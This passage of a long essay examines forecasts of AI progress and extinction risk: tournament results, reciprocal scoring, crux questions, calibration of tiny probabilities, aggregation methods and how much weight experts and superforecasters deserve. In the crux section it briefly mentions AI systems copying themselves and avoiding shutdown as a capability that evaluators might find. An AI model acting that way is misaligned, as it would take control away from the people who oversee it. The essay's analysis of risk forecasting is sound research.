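After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how their estimates would change if AGI arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. By these figures, a superforecaster who has since become convinced that AGI will come early should put the risk several times higher than before. But the two groups would still be far apart, so most of their disagreement is about what happens after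 AGI arrives.

### Four months of debate

Participants in the tournament first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts with people from their own group, then joined mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, and finally saw other teams' forecasts and arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage and win money for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months.

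They say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that the results will embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone who sincerely thinks the danger begins with much more capable systems would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones.

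Some participants gave more mundane reasons in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). They said that the work took longer than they expected, their motivation faded, and comment threads were a poor place for a complicated argument. But the institute found that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

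According to the announcement, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risks. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from different views of how dangerous the world is in general, which months of argument about AI would not change.

### A longer argument among fewer people

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

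After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Even the concerned group's change had little to do with the debate. Of the six people in that group who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The study rules out some simple explanations for the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group.

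The two groups disagreed about how quickly the consequences would follow, and the sceptics expected any disaster to take much longer. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. But the sceptics still gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, compared with the concerned group's 40%.

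This disagreement reflected different ideas about which past cases matter. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

Forecasting training would not settle this disagreement. CHAMPS KNOW taught people to ask how often similar events had happened. This helped in politics, where forecasters could usually agree on which events were similar. On AI catastrophe, both sides follow the advice but choose different comparisons and reach opposite conclusions. The study can't show whether forecasting skill leads people to choose the sceptics' comparison, because it recruited people for their views and nearly all the skilled forecasters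 were on one side.

### Whether accurate forecasters see less risk

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved short-run questions with their views on several long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so accuracy on the short-run questions gives little reason to believe the low estimates of extinction over the high ones.

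This counts against the claim that good forecasters have shown people worried about AI catastrophe to be right or wrong. But it is only weak evidence that short-run skill is unrelated to long-run judgement, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose the true correlation between lasting skill and views on risk is 0.3, and only a quarter of the variation in scores on these questions reflects lasting skill. The correlation in the data would then be about 0.15, which chance alone could produce among 169 people.

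The groups also differed very little in accuracy, so any relationship between accuracy and concern about AI would have been hard to detect. The mix of subjects may have hidden one too. If people who expect fast change worry more about AI, their bad results on clean energy could have cancelled out their good results on AI.

Even a correlation between short-run accuracy and forecasts of extinction would have shown only what good short-run forecasters believe about extinction, not whether their skill extends to forecasting it.

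### Predicting other people's forecasts

Researchers have looked for predictions they can score now rather than in 2100. One method is reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict what another group of skilled forecasters will say. Forecasters score well if their answers are close to the other group's median, and they receive their scores within days.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains when this should encourage honest work. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any research. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always researches a question carefully, and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer, their best strategy is to do the research too.

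Forecasters may still ignore something they know if they think the other team doesn't know it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a useful article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with known outcomes. They randomly assigned people to be scored on how well they predicted other forecasters' answers, to be scored on their own accuracy, or to a control group with neither incentive. The two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 US policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths, and the researchers still considered the ranking sensible in hindsight.

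These results show that reciprocal scoring can make people work as hard as ordinary scoring does, but not that it can correct a mistake everyone shares. In 2022, someone who perfectly predicted the superforecasters' answers about AI benchmarks would have earned an excellent reciprocal score while repeating their error.

The tournament used the method for its questions about 2050 and 2100. Superforecasters scored better than experts, and within both groups, people with better scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though the expert figure comes from only five people.

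Hadshar points out a weakness in this apparent evidence for the low estimates. The two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well, and superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their scores may reflect how well they know their colleagues.

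Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such scores a silver standard and advise treating them warily, as imperfect substitutes for real outcomes. They suggest scoring forecasts both this way and against outcomes on questions that will eventually resolve, to find out how well one score predicts the other. Researchers can do this fairly soon for the tournament's 2030 questions, but a good match over eight years would not show whether the scores would also match for questions about 2100.

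### Nearer questions that bear on the distant one

Another method is to find an event that will happen or not within a few years and that would change people's estimates of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues call such a question a crux. If C is the nearer event, a consistent forecaster's estimates must satisfy:

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe if C) + P(not C) × P(catastrophe if not C)

In one of their examples, a concerned person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of C at 20%. The risk estimate will fall to 6.2% if C happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, the two figures average 25%. A question that would leave the estimate at 25% either way would be useless as a crux.

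One of the best cruxes in the study was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mistrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, and the concerned participants would be reassured if years passed without one. Still, learning the answer should on average narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Many popular topics for AI forecasts, including AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many capabilities, were weak cruxes. People can therefore agree about next year's benchmarks, and forecast them well, and still disagree as much as before about the risk of extinction.

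In 2024, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional trees to try to find better questions. A conditional tree is a diagram of events leading towards a distant outcome, with a probability for each event that depends on the ones before it. The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their probability of extinction from AI. The questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites.

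Nine times a small amount may still be small. "Informative" here means only that the superforecasters expected to change their minds. Nobody can check whether the change they expected is the right size, because the two conditional probabilities of catastrophe are as hard to score as the original one. People may also fail to revise their forecasts as they said they would.

The answer to a nearer-term question can change a forecast of catastrophe. In its 2025 study of biological risk, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, but 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of solving problems in laboratory experiments. Such an AI could give people without specialist training advice they would otherwise need from an expert.

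Most participants, both biology experts and superforecasters, did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025. By the median expert's own figures, the risk was therefore five times as high as the unconditional estimate.

The result does not confirm the 1.5% estimate. A model can pass a written test without enabling a novice to do the laboratory work, and the experts also thought that safeguards could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. The study shows that people misjudged a step towards catastrophe, but it does not measure how likely the remaining steps are.

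### Telling 0.1% from 1%

Even with past cases to learn from, people would need a lot of them to become calibrated about small risks. Suppose a forecaster gives each of many similar events a 0.1% chance, and a critic thinks the true figure is 1%. If the critic is right, the chance that none of n independent events happens is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. The forecaster therefore needs about 300 cases without an event before the critic's figure starts to look implausible.

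Even then, if the 0.1% forecast is right, there is a 26% chance of at least one event in those 300 cases, which would leave the dispute unsettled. With 473 cases and a rule that allows one event, the chance of failing to rule out the critic's figure drops to about 8%. Distinguishing the two median forecasts for extinction, 0.38% and 3%, would take about 100 comparable cases, and there is only one.

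The Brier score, the usual scoring rule, also gives people little reason to distinguish between small probabilities. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is 0.1% worsens their expected score by about 0.00008. Someone who says 60% when the true chance is 50% worsens it by 0.01, more than 100 times as much, although the first person's estimate is ten times too high. Tetlock and colleagues mention logarithmic scoring as an alternative, because it severely penalizes people who give a tiny probability to something that happens. It penalizes the first error about a third as much as the second, but forecasts still can't be scored until their outcomes are known.

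A correction learned on ordinary questions can change small probabilities by a large factor. Le's equation for market prices, applied with a slope of 0.69, changes 70% to 64% and 0.38% to 2.1%. With a slope of 1.32, it changes 70% to 75% and 0.38% to 0.06%. So two forecasters whose corrections differ modestly in the middle of the scale could give probabilities of extinction that differ more than thirtyfold, even if neither has learned anything about AI.

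Untrained people's estimates depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. The tournament's organisers asked college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a later survey, they asked people from the same sample to complete "1 in X", after showing them examples such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The examples may have caused much of the drop. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among experts, who had already thought about the subject, and among superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities.

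Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose giving forecasters practice in simulated worlds, where they could make many judgements below 1% and find out how often the events happened. This would train calibration at the low probabilities relevant to catastrophe, using thousands of cases that history can't provide. It could teach people to use small numbers consistently. It would remain unclear whether they could recognise a 0.1% risk outside the simulation. That is also a question of far transfer, and a harder one than whether trivia training improves football forecasts.

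### Whether these probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. In their view, policymakers can trust a probability if it is based on past cases, as an insurer's estimate of car accidents is, or on a well-tested theory. Forecasts of extinction from AI have neither basis, so they rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as feelings dressed up as numbers.

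They don't think a forecaster's track record solves this, since skill at forecasting rare or unique events can't be measured the way it can for ordinary events. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe in the risk are more likely to study it. They argue that a government restricting what people may do should give reasons its citizens can examine, and that a number alone doesn't provide such reasons. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk is large or negligible.

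The evidence supports much of this. Neither side in the tournament made more accurate short-run forecasts, and the two sides still disagreed after months of debate. No experiment has shown that training improves forecasts of probabilities this small.

The main reply is that people who make decisions rely on probabilities even if they refuse to state them. Tetlock and colleagues make this argument against Nassim Taleb, who favours strong precautions against extreme risks. They say that without some judgement of which disasters are plausible, anyone with a frightening story could veto any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. The same reasoning applies to people who oppose precautions against AI, because rejecting a precaution implies a judgement that the risk is too low to justify it.

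Some arithmetic shows how much this reply achieves. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, and its cost is as bad as 100,000 deaths. It is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.125%:

100,000 / (0.1 × 800,000,000) = 0.00125

The superforecasters' 2.13% and the experts' 12% are both well above that threshold, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If acting did as much harm as five million deaths, the threshold would be 6.25%, and the two groups would reach opposite conclusions. Every decision implies that the risk is above or below some threshold, as Tetlock and colleagues say, but nobody has to know the exact risk to make one. The unreliability that worries Narayanan and Kapoor does the most harm when the threshold falls between the estimates.

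In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) examined a real decision of that kind, whether speeding up science is worth the danger that it will help people engineer deadly viruses. He took his estimates of the danger from the tournament. By his calculation, the experts' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction was 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the experts' figures imply that faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the answer depends on which group one trusts, and nobody can score either group's estimates.

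Policymakers could also ask for more than one number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, compares the problem to rolling a die after seeing only three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Someone might estimate a one-in-three chance of a star from those three sides. But the unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. Lohn calls the lower figure belief and the upper figure plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

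An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe could have strong evidence both for and against it, or hardly any evidence. Lohn suggests also asking how strong the evidence is on each side. A policymaker could then tell whether two experts disagree about the evidence or are both mostly guessing. The answers would still be personal judgements that nobody can score, and a policymaker who learns that an expert is mostly guessing would still have to decide whether to pay for precautions.

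## How much weight expert and community forecasts deserve

A forecast deserves more weight when its source has done well on similar questions, and credentials are a poor substitute for that record. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that experts often forecast badly in their own field and that superforecasting ability in one field doesn't necessarily extend to another. The same group can therefore deserve a lot of weight on next year's benchmark scores and much less on extinction risk.

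### Turning a record into a weight

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, can compare two groups that gave different probabilities to something that then happened:

new odds on A over B = old odds × (probability A gave the outcome / probability B gave it)

Based on the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, experts considered the score that AI reached on MATH 2.3 times as likely as superforecasters did. The ratio was 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad gold medal.

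If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two groups would end up 98% sure that the experts were the better guide. If the results count as a single surprise, the geometric mean of the ratios, about 3 to 1, is a reasonable figure, and that person would end up about 74% sure.

The lower figure is closer to the truth, because all four results came from the same rapid progress in language models, and two of the tests were in mathematics. Even a moderate correlation of 0.5 between each pair removes most of the apparent evidence, leaving four questions with about as much information as 1.6 independent ones and odds of roughly 5 to 1.

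The exact odds often matter less than they seem to. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 5%, odds of 3 to 1 in the experts' favor give 7%, and odds of 65 to 1 give 8.9%.

These odds also don't measure how accurate the better group was in absolute terms. A forecaster who had given each of the four outcomes a 50% chance would beat the experts by odds of 31 to 1 if the questions were independent, and by about 2.4 to 1 if the four outcomes amounted to a single surprise. The update applies only to AI capabilities, since the experts' greater confidence in fast progress made their clean energy forecasts worse.

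### How many people a crowd is worth

A hundred forecasters who agree may seem like a hundred pieces of evidence. But people who read the same papers and use the same methods tend to make the same mistakes. The earlier formula for correlated questions also works for people, where n is the number of forecasters and r is the correlation between their errors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If forecasters' errors are correlated at r = 0.5, the average of 100 forecasts is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones, and adding a thousand more would hardly help. If each person's forecast is typically off by 20 percentage points, the average of these 100 would be off by about 14 points, compared with about 2 if their errors were independent.

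An additional forecaster who is as accurate as each of the 100, but thinks differently enough to make unrelated errors, therefore deserves about a third of the total weight. Nobody can measure r for forecasts of AGI or extinction, since there are no outcomes to compare them with, but the tournament results suggest that r is well above zero for forecasts of AI progress.

Large surveys are easy to misread for the same reason, since measuring researchers' beliefs more precisely doesn't make those beliefs more accurate. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, about four times as many as in 2022, and could estimate the average view more precisely. They attribute this precision to the larger sample, not to greater agreement among researchers.

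### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging removes noise but leaves any bias that most people share. Political scientists have measured both effects in their own forecasts.

Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, regularly asks political scientists how likely harmful events are, such as election violence that kills more than ten people. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compared these forecasts with what happened for 69 events, which had an average of about 250 forecasts each. The experts gave the events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% happened.

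| Brier score (lower is better) | Original | Corrected for pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median forecast | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Taking the median improved the score only to 0.17, the same as forecasting 22% every time. Correcting individual forecasts for pessimism helped more, and doing both helped most.

Little corrected the forecasts by fitting a curve that shows how often events happened at each stated probability, then replacing each forecast with the figure on the curve. This worked because the experts were good at telling which events were more likely. Of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50%, only one happened, compared with 13 of the 16 with a median above 75%. The experts had good resolution but poor calibration, which is when recalibration is most useful.

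The improvement on new events would probably be smaller, because Little seems to have fitted and tested the curve on the same 69 events. The curve also makes its largest changes in the middle of the scale, where there are only about 13 events.

Developers of forecasting bots often use a simpler correction, a straight line in log-odds like the one Le fitted to market prices. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this correction improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones.

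### Correcting for a bias that has changed

Recalibration assumes that forecasters will keep making the same mistake. Bright Line Watch based its correction on events from before Donald Trump's second term, then applied it to forecasts about that term.

In Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025), experts gave a 51% chance that before 2026 Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops inside the country. Metaculus users gave 20%. Across the events in the survey, the correction brought the two groups close together. This made the results look sensible at first, but agreement doesn't show that either group is right.

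Later forecasts provide a small test. In Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America* (2025), the correction lowered the estimated chance that the government would suspend habeas corpus (the right to challenge detention in court) before 2027 from 50% to 14%. It lowered the estimated chance that Justice Department leaders would override normal procedures to pursue a critic or opponent of the president from about 70% to 41%, while Metaculus users put that chance at 67%.

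Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) records that by August 2026 the Justice Department event had happened and habeas corpus had not been suspended. The correction raised the squared error on the first forecast from 0.09 to 0.35. If habeas corpus is not suspended by the end of the year, the correction will have lowered the error on the second from 0.25 to 0.02. The two changes nearly cancel out, and two events are too few to show whether the experts are still too pessimistic.

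A wider set of events gives some reason for doubt. Of the 37 events that Bright Line Watch and Metaculus were tracking for 2025 and 2026, 11 (30%) had happened by August, with more than four months to go, compared with 22% of Little's events. Part of the increase may come from differences between the two lists.

The same problem affects anyone who wants to raise forecasts of AI progress because earlier ones were too low. The panel's superforecasters have already raised their estimates of AI's effect on society, so a correction based on their 2022 forecasts could fix an error they have partly fixed. The direction of the error also varies. One respondent to the AI Digest survey was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores in 2025 and much too cautious about revenue, so raising all of that respondent's forecasts would have made the benchmark ones worse.

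A correction based on people's general habits could also backfire. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) notes that people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events. Correcting for this would have lowered the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for an Olympiad gold medal, making it less accurate. A correction is safest when it is based on recent forecasts by the same people on the same kind of question, and few such records exist for AI.

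### Combining 0.38% and 3%

The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts gave median probabilities of 0.38% and 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100. The plain average is 1.69%. The alternative is to average in log-odds:

- ln(0.0038 / 0.9962) = −5.57
- ln(0.03 / 0.97) = −3.48
- The average is −4.52, which converts back to about 1.1%.

The plain average is correct if one of the two groups has the right probability and each is equally likely to be right. Averaging in log-odds instead gives a figure about equally far from both in relative terms, nearly three times the superforecasters' figure and a little over a third of the experts'.

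Either method can give one group's extreme forecast too much influence. If the superforecasters had said 0.0001%, the log-odds average would fall to about 0.02%, while the plain average would still be 1.5%. The log-odds average would then depend heavily on how small the superforecasters' number was, even though people are bad at telling tiny probabilities apart. If the experts had said 50%, the plain average would be 25%, almost regardless of the superforecasters' forecast, while the log-odds average would be about 6%.

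For extinction, the plain average is the safer choice because the superforecasters' low figure is based on judgement, not a long record of forecasting rare events. But the choice between 1.1% and 1.7% matters less than the underlying eightfold disagreement.

### How wording changes the answer

Averaging and recalibration can't help if people's answers depend on how researchers phrase the question. Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The first group gave a 50% chance by 2047 and the second by 2116, almost 70 years later, even though the dates should be close because occupations are made up of tasks.

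A gap of more than 60 years also appeared in the surveys of 2016 and 2022, and Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Before answering, the occupations group had forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers. They had also tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Some may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

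The answer format also affects the forecasts. Half the researchers named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. On the tasks question, the 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. Grace and colleagues had no evidence that either format was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

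Practice on trivia doesn't teach anyone which question format to trust. Each researcher also saw only one version, so even a careful one couldn't have noticed the contradiction. Readers can at least compare surveys that used the same wording. The 34-year answer was still shorter than researchers' overall answer of 37 years in 2022, so the shift towards earlier dates is more reliable than any particular date.

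### Who chooses to answer

A group's forecast also depends on who is in it. In the same survey, the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task was 11 years earlier among those who had been undergraduates in Asia than among the rest. If their share of the sample rose by 20 percentage points, the average date would move about two years earlier without anyone changing their forecast.

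Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, while forecasting sites may attract a particular kind of technologist. Investors in AI companies might also try to move prediction market prices, which is easiest when few others are trading. Forecasting sites need questions that can be settled, so they often define AGI by a lower standard than surveys do, which makes their dates earlier.

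Little's results show that who is in a group of experts can affect its accuracy as well as its opinions. Specialists in American politics were less pessimistic and more accurate than other political scientists. Experts who rated American democracy lowest did only slightly better than if they had answered 50% every time. People who had completed at least ten surveys were more accurate than those who had completed one or two, though it isn't clear whether they improved with practice or less accurate people dropped out.

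Researchers can reweight a sample if they know how it differs from the population they care about, but nobody knows what the right population is for AI forecasts. Calibration training could improve respondents' answers, but it can't supply the views of people who didn't respond.

### Whom to trust on next year's benchmarks

The case for relying on trend extrapolation is the strongest. In the 2022 tournament, even the median of participants' forecasts didn't beat a formula that extended the current trend, though most of those questions were not about AI. A trend is also easy to calculate and for others to check. But someone has to choose the scale and the starting point, and those choices can change the answer a lot, as they did with FrontierMath.

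Experts can help when they know something that the trend leaves out, such as errors in a test that limit how high scores can go. When experts and superforecasters disagree, the tournament's odds of about 3 to 1 are a reason to prefer the experts' view.

There is at least one counterexample, on a subject superforecasters know well. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey from the winter of 2025–26 on when AI would beat superforecasters' score on that benchmark. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. AI had probably caught up by July 2026, so the superforecasters were closest. Good Judgment says many of them expected an early date because of how the benchmark works, and did not think beating their score would prove much. Familiarity with the benchmark seems to have mattered more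 than being a superforecaster or an expert.

Expert and community forecasts probably deserve some weight on these questions, because people will soon find out if a forecaster does badly. But someone who can wait for the result or test the AI system directly may not need a forecast.

### Whom to trust on the arrival of AGI

Extrapolation is harder when nobody knows which point on the trend counts as AGI. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to four and a half months, it will reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in mid-to-late 2029. If each doubling took a year, it would reach that length in 2035. Even that wouldn't settle whether AI counts as AGI, because long software projects are only one part of what people do at work.

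Models based on computing power have a similar problem. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when researchers could afford the computing power they might need to match a human brain, with a median of about 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that versions with newer data give dates around 2030, and that modest changes to assumptions about the brain can move the result by decades.

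AI researchers know the technology, but they have no record of forecasting AGI. In large surveys, the date by which AI was given a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023, which doesn't fit the criticism that people always place AGI 15 to 25 years away. But most of that change came in a single year, so either the old date or the new one must have been a poor guide. The median forecast on Metaculus moved even further, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus forecasts can change with the news faster than an annual survey can, which makes them more useful for noticing a change than for estimating a date.

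The argument for giving weight to superforecasters' forecasts is that AGI depends on more than technology. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment says that machines rely on the past when data is sparse and conditions are changing, which leaves room for human judgement. But superforecasters also rely on past frequencies, which misled them about AI. Their experience is more relevant to predicting how governments and the public will respond.

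The best forecasters of AI capabilities may be weakest at predicting political and social responses to AI, as Nardo warned in December 2026. *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted a larger surge of AI propaganda than occurred, and an internet split into separate ideological systems, which did not happen. *AI 2027* expected China to centralise its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Forecasters cannot extrapolate a trend to predict whether the US and China will negotiate over AI, or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash.

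Nardo's evidence is two scenarios that share a lead author, so it doesn't establish a general rule. But it fits the limited transfer between subjects in other studies, and it suggests dividing the question. Suppose capability forecasters give AGI a 60% chance by 2035 if governments don't slow it down and 20% if they do, and political forecasters see a 30% chance of a slowdown. The combined forecast is:

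0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

Each group then answers the part on which it has the more relevant record.

Sarma and colleagues argue against relying on anyone's predicted date for AGI. They suggest preparing for several possible futures and deciding in advance which events would change the plan, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. This approach suits preparations that would be useful whenever AGI arrives. It is less helpful to someone who must decide now how quickly to spend a fixed budget, because any rate of spending implies a view about the date.

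### Whom to trust on catastrophe

The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is some reason to give more weight to their extinction forecasts. But that record is mainly evidence about how fast AI will advance, and the two groups disagree mostly about what happens after AGI arrives. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive by 2070, but trusts superforecasters about its consequences, should put the risk of extinction at about 1%, the superforecasters' estimate on that assumption. The experts' estimate on the same assumption was 6%, and no resolved question shows that it is more accurate.

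The main argument for superforecasters is that experts may exaggerate the dangers they study, as the political scientists did. But the political scientists exaggerated by fewer percentage points when their forecasts were low. When they gave events less than a 10% chance, their forecasts averaged 5%, and about 3% of those events happened. There is no evidence that AI experts share this bias, and if they had it to the same relative degree, correcting for it would lower their 3% forecast for extinction to about 2%, still about five times the superforecasters' figure.

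Extrapolation can't provide a probability of extinction because there are no past cases. It can help forecast when AI will gain dangerous abilities, but not how often people or AI systems would use them to cause a catastrophe, or whether safeguards would hold.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on none of these sources, which works when a policy is worthwhile whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%. When the choice depends on where in that range the risk lies, the two groups deserve roughly equal weight, and decision-makers should say how their decision would change if either group were right.
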